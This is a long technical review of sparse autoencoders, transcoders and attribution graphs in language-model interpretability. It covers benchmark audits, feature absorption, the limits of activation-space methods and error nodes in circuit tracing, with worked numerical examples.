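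Ordinary SAEs may contain such a component too. Korznikov and colleagues followed a JumpReLU SAE through training. It explained 86% of the variance at the end, and had already reached 82% after a tenth of the steps. At that earlier point, its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting values, so about 64% of each direction's squared length lay along its starting direction. The researchers conclude that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction through small adjustments to random directions. The rest of training may still bring the directions closer to features, even though it improves reconstruction only slightly.

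Korznikov and colleagues have since narrowed their conclusion. In February 2026 they wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, now says that evaluation metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. It also specifies that three of the four SAE types did badly on the artificial data. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the comparison alone can't explain why a restricted SAE and an ordinary one get the same score. Either the ordinary one has learned little more or the test can't detect what it has learned.

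### Random networks and different random seeds

*Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, found that SAEs produce interpretable latents even for transformers with random, untrained weights. This is probably because a random network still gives different words different activations. A latent that fires on one group of related words can then look meaningful, although the network does nothing useful with that group. Interpretable latents may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. An SAE for a trained network may still find learned features, but a high interpretability score isn't enough to show that it has.

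Another check is to train the same SAE twice from different random starting values. If there is one correct set of features and SAEs find it, both runs should learn the same latents. Chanin cites a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of the features were shared between such runs.

Two SAEs could share only 30% of their latents even if every latent were right. This would happen if a network had 400,000 equally prominent features and each SAE correctly learned a random 120,000 of them. But SAEs don't seem to learn features at random. On the long-tailed artificial data, almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If SAEs on real networks also mostly learn common features, two runs should share more correct latents than in this example. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from latents that don't correspond to any particular feature, like the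 arbitrary ones that Delisle and Tan found reconstructing massive activations.

High agreement between seeds wouldn't prove that the latents were right either, because two runs can make the same mistake. In the earlier example of a dog latent that also writes part of the labrador direction, the error minimises the training loss, so every run might learn it. Agreement tests whether the data and training method lead to the same latents each time, but the network could still use different directions.

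### The audit of SAEBench

Whether researchers can improve SAEs depends on whether the benchmarks can recognise a better one. Chanin's audit of SAEBench in May 2026 covered six of its tests. Besides interpretability, causal editing and sparse probing, they included a version of sparse probing based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. The other two test what happens when an experimenter removes latents:

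- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as one of four professions, and checks whether classifiers for the other classes still work.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts from a classifier trained on data in which two attributes always go together, such as profession and gender. It removes the latents for the unwanted attribute and measures how much the classifier's bias shrinks.

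To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. From the spread, he calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ before a single run of each can be trusted. This threshold was 0.035 for ordinary sparse probing with one latent and 0.004 for the 113-task version. For TPP it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094 when 50 latents were removed, so a single comparison would be almost useless.

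By this standard, the gap of 0.03 between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE on sparse probing is too small to interpret from one run of each. Korznikov and colleagues' margins of error, 0.014 for the baseline and 0.026 for the trained SAE, are also about as large as the gap. It is therefore hard to call the trained SAE better, but the result is also weak evidence that the two are equally good.

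Chanin then tested SAEs repeatedly during training, assuming that a good metric should generally improve. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. With 500 latents removed, TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, which would imply that more training makes an SAE worse. SCR scores still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at the metric's standard setting of 10 latents.

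The other tests mostly improved with training, but many couldn't distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were versions of the 113-task probing benchmark, and one measured causal editing. On ordinary probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. A researcher who trained each variant once could therefore choose a design because of chance differences between seeds.

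Reconstruction measures were the most stable in the audit. They can reliably identify which SAE reconstructs better, but the artificial data show that this SAE hasn't necessarily found better features.

To check the benchmarks against known features, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, where he knew the 16,384 true features. He ranked his 35 SAEs by how well their directions matched those features, then calculated the rank correlation between that ranking and each benchmark's, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation for TPP was −0.03 at its standard setting. For SCR, it was 0.65 when the benchmark removed 10 latents. When it removed 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even at its standard setting, SCR placed 11 trained SAEs above an artificial "perfect" SAE that Chanin had built from 4,096 of the true features and their exact strengths.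 He could not test interpretability or causal editing this way, because interpretability tests need real text and causal editing needs a real language model.

Sparse probing did much better. With 16 latents, its correlation with the true ranking was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of concept. SAEs with better directions usually scored higher on it, which is evidence against dismissing all the benchmarks because of the random baselines. But sparse probing stopped distinguishing between good SAEs long before they were perfect. For concepts that corresponded to a single true feature, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average cosine similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

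## The argument that activations do not reveal what a network computes

Researchers can compare an SAE's latents with the features they built into artificial data. For a real network, the activations of one layer may not contain enough information to identify the features, however well an SAE reconstructs those activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq argued this in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post they wrote at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

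Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument applies to any method that explains a layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs, principal component analysis and the inspection of single neurons. Such a method tends to find features of the activations, which might be the ones that describe the activation vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model would instead give the simplest diagram of the whole computation, with a node for each feature and as few connections as possible. The two sets of features can differ because a network may ignore some of the structure in its activations, and because the activations of one layer don't show how the next layer uses them. Chughtai and Bushnaq give four examples.

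### Structure that the network ignores

Suppose a network takes in two numbers, x and y, and outputs x + 2y. Every point (x, y) in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network has not learned this. An SAE could approximate the curve with hundreds of latents, one for each short segment. Each latent would fire on a recognisable group of inputs, and the reconstruction would be accurate. Yet the network's weights are 1 and 2, and they would compute the same function if the points filled the whole plane.

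Text contains far more statistical regularities than a network of limited size can learn to use. Activations are transformations of the text, so they retain many regularities that the network does not use. Fully understanding a network's activations could therefore be harder than fully understanding the network. Heap and colleagues found interpretable latents in untrained transformers, which is consistent with this argument because those networks had learned nothing. Chughtai and Bushnaq add that the latents an SAE finds depend heavily on its training text, although the network's own features presumably stay the same.

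A curve also causes problems when the network does use it. Suppose the activations lie on a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE approximates the curve with 500 latents, but the network's later layers read it along 100 directions, with 60 covering the tenth of the curve that matters most for the output and 40 covering the rest. If the SAE spaces its latents evenly, it has only 50 on the important tenth and 450 on the rest. Training can't correct the spacing, because the loss treats equal errors the same wherever they occur on the curve. GPT-2 Small's encoding of a token's position is a curve of this kind, and SAEs trained on the vectors that enter the first layer find a set of latents that approximates it.

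### Properties and their combinations

Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can perfectly reconstruct these activations in two ways. It can have latents for blue, red, square and circle, and use two of them for each object. Or it can have one latent for each kind of object and use one at a time. The L0 is 2 with separate latents and 1 with combined ones, so training favours a "red square" latent over separate "red" and "square" latents.

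The older penalty on the latents' strengths favours the combinations too. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length one, two separate latents have a total strength of 2, while one combined latent has a strength of √2, or about 1.4. Adjusting the penalty would probably not help, because the combined latents are sparser at any setting.

A larger dictionary can be worse, because its latents can represent combinations of features instead of the individual features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. With six latents, an SAE can have one for each colour and each shape. With nine, it can have one for each combination of colour and shape, which reduces its L0 from 2 to 1.

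Sparsity doesn't always favour latents for combinations. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, a dictionary with a latent for each pair has nine active latents, while one with separate latents for colours and shapes has six. One of the authors made this general point in the discussion under the post, but added that the network might still use the less sparse description. If later layers process blue squares differently from all other objects, "blue square" could be one of the network's features, but the activations would be the same if they didn't.

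### A layer that computes squares

A network can also use a quantity that no single neuron represents. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². A smaller version has three neurons, which compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). The next layer multiplies their activations by the readout weights 1, 2 and 2 and adds the results. At x = 3, the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Between 0 and 3, the output equals x² at whole numbers and is at most 0.25 too high elsewhere.

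Principal component analysis of the activations doesn't find the direction that the network uses. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3, the first principal component is (0.77, 0.59, 0.22), which accounts for 96% of the variance. The readout direction, scaled to length one, is (0.33, 0.67, 0.67), and its cosine similarity with the first principal component is only 0.80. Reading the activations along the first principal component, scaled to give 9 at x = 3, would give about 1.9 at x = 1 and 5.2 at x = 2, where the network gives 1 and 4.

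No other method could find it from the activations alone, because the next layer might have different weights. With the readout (1, −2, 2), the same three neurons tell whether a whole number is odd:

| x | Activations | Output with readout (1, 2, 2) | Output with readout (1, −2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 1 |

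The two networks have identical activations on every input and differ only in the next layer's weights, so the same SAE would fit both equally well.

As in the earlier example of the lost 0.2, the same reconstruction error can be harmless in one network and serious in the other. The direction (1, −2, 2) accounts for only 0.7% of the variance. Replacing the values along it with their average would barely change the squaring network's output, but the other network could no longer distinguish odd numbers from even ones.

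Latents can look meaningful here without matching either readout. An SAE could reconstruct the activations exactly using three latents with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The first latent's strength rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The second does the same as x goes from 1 to 2, and the third as x goes from 2 to 3. A person could easily label all three. At full strength, they add 1, 3 and 5 to the squaring network's output, which gives 9 at x = 3, but none of them represents x².

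### Many computations in one layer

With a single output, the readout weights reveal which direction matters, so Chughtai and Bushnaq extend the example with superposition. They imagine an MLP layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each of which needs ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron then takes part in 20 functions on average. This can work if few of the functions are active on any one input.

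Each function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace of the activations, but later layers may use only one direction in it. The other nine are by-products of building the function out of ReLUs. An SAE trained on the activations cannot pick out the useful direction. Its latents would still tend to lie near these subspaces, so many would fire on inputs related to a single function and seem to make sense. But a researcher who traced how the next layer uses the latents would find a complicated set of connections between them, even where the underlying computation is simple.

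A network may compute a feature but represent it only weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their input. How strongly a network represented each feature depended on how complex and common the feature was and how early the network learned it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) explains that simple, linear features can dominate the activations at the expense of complex ones. Analyses that look for high variance, such as principal component analysis, then give a skewed account of the computation.

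Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone without the key can learn almost nothing from the intermediate values, although the computation is exact. There is no obvious reason why training would make a network hide its computation this way, so the example shows only that activations can, in principle, reveal almost nothing about what a system computes.

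### Splitting and absorption in trained SAEs

Trained SAEs also divide features in ways that the network may not. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad one, which often happens when researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No latent for punctuation in general remains, although that may be the category the network uses.

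Splitting isn't always a problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. They note that both latents are easy to find, and that some tasks may call for two instead of one.

They were more concerned about a related failure they named absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for dogs and another for labradors. Both should fire on a labrador. But the SAE can use one fewer active latent if the labrador latent also writes the dog direction and the dog latent stays off. The reconstruction is just as good, but the dog latent now means "dogs except labradors", and its usual examples would not reveal the exception.

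Chanin and colleagues produced absorption with four artificial features that had perpendicular directions. One was present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stayed off whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent added both directions to the reconstruction. This reduced the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 per sample without affecting the reconstruction. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in such cases. Even partial absorption reduces the latents' total strength, so training can reach full absorption in small steps.

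"A is for Absorption" used spelling to look for absorption in language models, because the first letter of every token is known. Gemma 2 2B saw a few examples of words with their first letters, then had to give the first letter of another word. At layer 3, one Gemma Scope latent fired on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The second latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the first's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the probe's direction.

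To check that the model used this, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The effect was far larger than for any other latent. After they took the S direction out of the latent's output, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the S direction for "short" as well, even though the SAE's latent for S was off.

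They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The true amount is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases in which the main latents were completely off and one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest. They also couldn't measure it after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to the token where it gives its answer.

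Absorption loses no information, since the reconstruction contains the S direction either way. But it is a problem for anyone who uses a single latent as a detector, because a latent for deception could have exceptions as arbitrary as "short". The Matryoshka design makes absorption harder, since its smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct the activation without the more specific latents. Absorption still has the same cause as the red squares example, which is that the network uses one direction for many inputs, and a description that divides that direction up is sparser.

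### Latents that break into further latents

If SAEs found the network's own features, larger SAEs should eventually agree on a single list. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They tested whether SAEs find a canonical list, using eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

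To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, they inserted latents from a larger one into it. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined SAE was adding it twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on text where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Smaller SAEs therefore omit some features entirely, rather than just describing them more coarsely.

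Other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues tried to break such latents into parts with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions that another SAE has learned. Theirs had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given a description of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time (chance is 20%). The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

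These results show that SAEs of different sizes divide up the same activations differently, so they can't all have found the network's own units, but that doesn't make "Einstein" the wrong unit. One later layer might use the whole Einstein direction, while another uses only the part it shares with the directions for other scientists. A meta-SAE can't settle this, because it is also trained to give a sparse description, without regard to what later layers do. It also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

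### Testing directions by changing them

Several commenters on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post pointed out that researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activation along it and observing the output. These tests can expose structure that is irrelevant to the computation. In the network that outputs x + 2y, the output changes by the same simple rule whether a point moves along the curve or off it, so the curve can't matter to the computation.

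Interventions are worse at distinguishing the right direction from one close to it. In the squaring network, moving the activations one unit along their main direction raises the output by 2.4, compared with 3 for one unit along the readout direction. A researcher who tried only the main direction would see a large effect and might conclude that the network uses that direction. They would notice the mistake only if they knew how large the effect of the right direction should be or tried many other directions.

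Steering experiments show that the text on which a latent fires can be a poor guide to its effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scores each latent using the tokens its direction promotes most. The input score is high if the latent fires on those tokens, and the output score is high if amplifying the latent makes the model produce them. In Gemma 2 models, latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were fairly ineffective even when they seemed to fit the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering.

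These studies support both sides. Interventions revealed which latents affect the output, but the researchers needed them because the activations had not shown this. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore keeps the SAE's latents but works out their roles from the weights. It calculates how each latent's direction interacts with parts of the model, without running the model on any text, then removes latents to check the predictions. If the SAE has divided up the activations badly, though, the method will describe the latents accurately but they will be the wrong units to study.

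### Using gradients

Gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly, can also show which directions matter. In the squaring network, the gradient is (1, 2, 2) for every x, so it gives the readout exactly, as a commenter on the post pointed out. But gradients depend on the weights of the later layers as well as the activations, so this success supports Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument more than it refutes it.

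Gradients would also be harder to interpret in a large network. If a layer computes thousands of functions, the gradient of the final output mixes their readouts and varies between inputs. One researcher in the discussion, as part of a project on weights, had tried to train for sparse effects on later layers and found the training brittle.

Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend using information from several layers, as end-to-end SAEs and transcoders do, or using the weights. They doubt that any public method, in its basic form, can handle all four of their examples. For instance, if a layer only rotates the plane, a transcoder could still learn one latent for each segment of an irrelevant curve. Researchers could instead build the right structure into an SAE, but they would have to know that structure first, and many hope to discover it by decomposing activations.

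### Whether the network's own units matter

Some readers of the post were less worried about finding the exact units. If an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", a person still learns that the network represents red things. They can also work out how the network uses colour. If a later neuron responds to red and ignores shape, both latents have the same effect on it, and comparing them shows that only the colour matters. On this view, an SAE translates the network's representations into terms people understand, and it doesn't have to preserve their original structure.

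One of the authors replied that the same defence would work for the raw coordinates of the activation, since they represent it without error and every feature is some combination of them. The whole task is to work out the right combinations from what later layers do, and that remains to be done. The commenter answered that SAE latents are still a better starting point, because a person can understand "red square" but not a list of raw coordinates.

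The difference matters more when there are more combinations. With two colours and two shapes, comparing latents is easy. With 20 colours and 50 shapes, there could be 1,000 combined latents instead of 70 separate ones, and a researcher would have to compare 50 latents to see that the network treats all red things alike. The defence also depends on the latents being as readable as they seem. Someone who reads the label "starts with S" without knowing about "short" learns something slightly false about the network.

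The authors concede that their argument is not conclusive, and one of them said this is why the title includes "may be". The four examples prove that activations can fail to identify a network's features, but they don't show how often this happens in language models. Decomposing one layer at a time could still be a useful first step, if the results are close enough to the network's features for researchers to correct them later. Absorption is the best evidence that the problem is real, because the interventions tied it to a direction that Gemma 2 used. But the problem is mild in this case, since researchers found the exceptions and could explain them.

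### Weights without data

Weights have the opposite weakness, since they determine what a network computes but not what its inputs mean. The readout (1, 2, 2) shows that a layer squares a number, but not whether the number is a distance or a dose of medicine. A commenter gave the example of a classifier that separates A from B. Someone who knew all its weights could not tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were, and the same weights might be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest using weights either instead of activations or in addition to them, so their proposal allows for this weakness.

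Activations are also a more practical place to begin because they are much smaller than weights. An activation in GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 numbers, while each of the two matrices in one of its MLP layers has about 2.4 million.

Weights alone may not identify a network's mechanisms. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights don't specify which decomposition the model uses. For example, the matrix of a two-dimensional layer that copies its input can be split into a part that copies the first coordinate and a part that copies the second. The same matrix can also be split into a part that copies the input's component along (0.6, 0.8) and a part that copies its component along (−0.8, 0.6).

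The input data can give a reason to choose one split over the other. If every input lies along either (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.8, 0.6), each input needs only one part of the second split but both parts of the first. Choosing the second split for this reason relies on sparsity again, so it carries some of the risk that led SAEs to "red square". However, the parts must also add up to the network's actual weights, whereas an SAE's latents only have to reconstruct the activations.

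## Transcoders and circuit tracing

Transcoders are meant to explain what a layer computes, though they are trained only on activations, without using the layer's weights. An SAE reconstructs its input activation, whereas a transcoder uses the activation entering a layer to predict the one leaving it, so it has to approximate the layer's computation. Researchers can then study the trained transcoder's weights in place of the layer's.

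Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), trained transcoders on MLP layers of GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. With the same symbols as for the SAE, a transcoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

and training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the MLP layer's input and y is its output. The important difference from an SAE is that the transcoder is trained to match y instead of x. At a given L0, replacing the layer with a transcoder raised the network's loss about as much as, or less than, replacing the layer's output with an SAE's reconstruction. The transcoder's latents were also about as readable as the SAE's. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

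### Reading connections from fixed weights

Transcoders help most when researchers study how one latent affects another. Suppose an SAE before the squaring layer from the earlier example has a latent for x, and an SAE after it has a latent for x². The three neurons between them switch on at different points, so raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 when x is near 0.5, by 0.3 near 1.5 and by 0.5 near 2.5. The connection between the two latents therefore has no single strength, and a strength measured on particular inputs may not hold for others.

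With transcoders, the nonlinearity is inside each latent, and everything between an earlier latent and a later one is linear. If the earlier latent has strength z and writes the direction d, and the later latent reads the direction e, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

z × (d · e)

For example, if d is (2, 1, 0) and e is (1, −1, 3), their dot product is 1, so the earlier latent contributes 4 × 1 = 4 when its strength z is 4. Only z depends on the text, because the dot product is a fixed property of the two transcoders.

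The same calculation can show what a latent responds to without running the network on any text. For one latent in GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the direction it reads by the vector for each token in the vocabulary. Surname endings such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko" scored highest, which suggests the latent fires mainly on Polish surnames.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with fixed connections in a model with millions of latents. All the latents read from and write to the same residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that never fire on the same text. For a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to unrelated latents. Multiplying each connection by a measure of how strongly the two latents fire together gave a more sensible list. But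 the result then depends on data as well as weights, and some pairs with tiny fixed connections ranked near the top.

### Replacing every MLP layer

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents read from one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to ℓ:

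ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

In this formula, z(k) holds the strengths of the latents that read from layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. The cross-layer transcoder is meant to shorten explanations. Networks often strengthen the same information over several layers, and ordinary transcoders need a new latent for it at each one. On a prompt about capital cities, they produced a seven-step chain consisting only of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents at layer 1.

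The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest ones compare as follows:

| Model | Latents | Average active per token | Error in MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

They then replaced all the MLP outputs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's reconstructions and left the attention layers in place. This "replacement model" had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement may be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Replacing every layer is a harsher test than replacing one, as in the GPT-4 experiment, because each layer receives input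 changed by the errors of earlier layers. The 50% figure does not directly measure agreement for Haiku, whose transcoder had almost twice the error.

### Error nodes

The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a "local" replacement model for each prompt. They ran the original on the prompt, recorded the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and added these errors back as constants. They also fixed the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at their values from the original run. The added errors guarantee that the local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so this agreement is not evidence for the explanation.

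The researchers draw the local model as an attribution graph, in which each recorded error appears as an error node. Suppose an MLP layer writes (1.0, 0.2) and the transcoder reconstructs only (1.0, 0). The error node supplies the missing (0, 0.2). A later latent that reads ten times the second coordinate still gets its input of 2, but all of that input comes from a node that nobody can interpret. The graph also can't show where the 0.2 came from, because error nodes have only outgoing connections.

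Samuel Marks and colleagues had included error nodes in sparse feature circuits, an earlier method that connects SAE latents instead of transcoder latents. The verb-agreement circuit that stopped working without its error terms was a sparse feature circuit. Adding the errors makes the account of the activations complete, but the interpretable latents may still contribute little to the network's output.

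### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. Haiku completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph starts from the tokens of the prompt and ends at the possible outputs. Its other nodes are the active latents and the error nodes, and the weight of each connection is how much one node contributes to another on this prompt. The researchers removed the nodes with little influence on the answer and grouped the rest by hand. In the simplified graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while the word "capital" activates latents that promote naming a capital. Both groups feed latents that promote "Austin".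 Another path runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the graph supports both answers to the question.

Unexplained error can enter at any of these steps. Suppose one of the Texas latents receives a total input of 10, with 7 from the Dallas latents, 1 directly from the tokens and 2 from error nodes. The graph then accounts for 80% of that latent's input. If the Dallas latents also receive input from error nodes, less than 80% of the Texas latent's activity traces back to the prompt.

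Ameisen and colleagues measured both quantities. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. In the 18-layer model's graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Error nodes therefore supplied 20% of the weighted inputs, but 39% of the influence on the answer started in them.

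The replacement score is lower because losses compound along a path. If each step accounts for 80% of its input, two steps account for 64% and four for 41%, so shorter paths lose less. On the telephone prompt, ordinary transcoders had nearly the same completeness, at 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

Removing minor nodes to make a graph readable loses more information. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default settings gave a graph of 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70. When someone asked Haiku in scrambled spelling to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused, and the latents for refusal were active, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them.

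Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They also warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because finding nothing suspicious would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

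### Attention patterns

Besides error nodes, the graphs have another gap, which is that they don't explain why the model reads one token and not another. An attention layer computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies information from those tokens according to the weights. Holding the weights fixed makes the copying linear, so the connections in a graph are simple to calculate, but it leaves out how the weights were computed.

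For some prompts, the graph omits most of what a researcher wants to know. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", small transformers complete it with "Sally" by finding a token that came after an earlier "Aunt". Haiku's graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" in the output. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

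*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the graphs to cover this. How much one token attends to another depends on products of their activations, so a researcher can divide it among pairs of latents, one from each token. In the first example, a latent for "this token is Aunt" might pair with one for "the token before this was Aunt". This makes the analysis more complex. With 200 active latents on each token, there are 40,000 pairs to consider for every attention head.

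### Matching outputs by a different route

Even a transcoder with no error could compute its output differently from the layer it replaces. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example. The layer returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two neurons per coordinate, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each input coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learned latents that matched the neurons almost exactly.

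Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), occur much more often than chance, for example in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fired on p and wrote p, and the latents for the first three coordinates shifted to stay off when p occurred. The layer itself does nothing special with p, but the extra latent let the transcoder reproduce p with one active latent instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. More repetition and a stronger penalty both made such latents more likely.

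A simplified version shows where the transcoder's output would differ from the layer's. The extra latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1), and the latent for each of the three coordinates reads that coordinate minus the other two. On p, only the extra latent fires, and the output (1, 1, 1) is correct. On (0.5, 0, 0), only the first coordinate's latent fires, and the output is also correct. But on (0.5, 0.5, 0), no latent fires, so the transcoder outputs zeros where the layer outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). If two of these coordinates are rarely nonzero together except in p, this mistake will barely raise the average error.

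The proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 raises only the first output of the layer. In the simplified transcoder it raises all three outputs by 0.1, because they come from the same latent. Olah therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the whole table for a large layer would take a lot of compute, but comparing the effects of small random changes gives the same result on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised latent, but the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly inaccurate.

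Matching Jacobians may not work as well in a language model. A transcoder can adjust its Jacobian by adding latents that barely fire but have large weights, without computing anything more faithfully. With superposition, an exact match may not be desirable either. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian contains one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons help to represent. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

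A different proposal, also from Anthropic researchers, changes what the units can do. In a sparse mixture of linear transforms, each unit applies a small matrix to the input instead of writing one fixed direction, and a gate determines whether the unit is active:

ŷ = g₁(x) M₁x + g₂(x) M₂x + …

A mixture suits the earlier case of a layer that only rotates its input, because it can represent the rotation exactly with one matrix, while a transcoder may need many latents to cover the different directions. It is also closer to a description of the layer's weights, because each unit is a linear computation. However, training still rewards matching the outputs with few active units, so a frequent input like p could still get its own unit. The change in design therefore doesn't by itself remove the incentive that Olah found.

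### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

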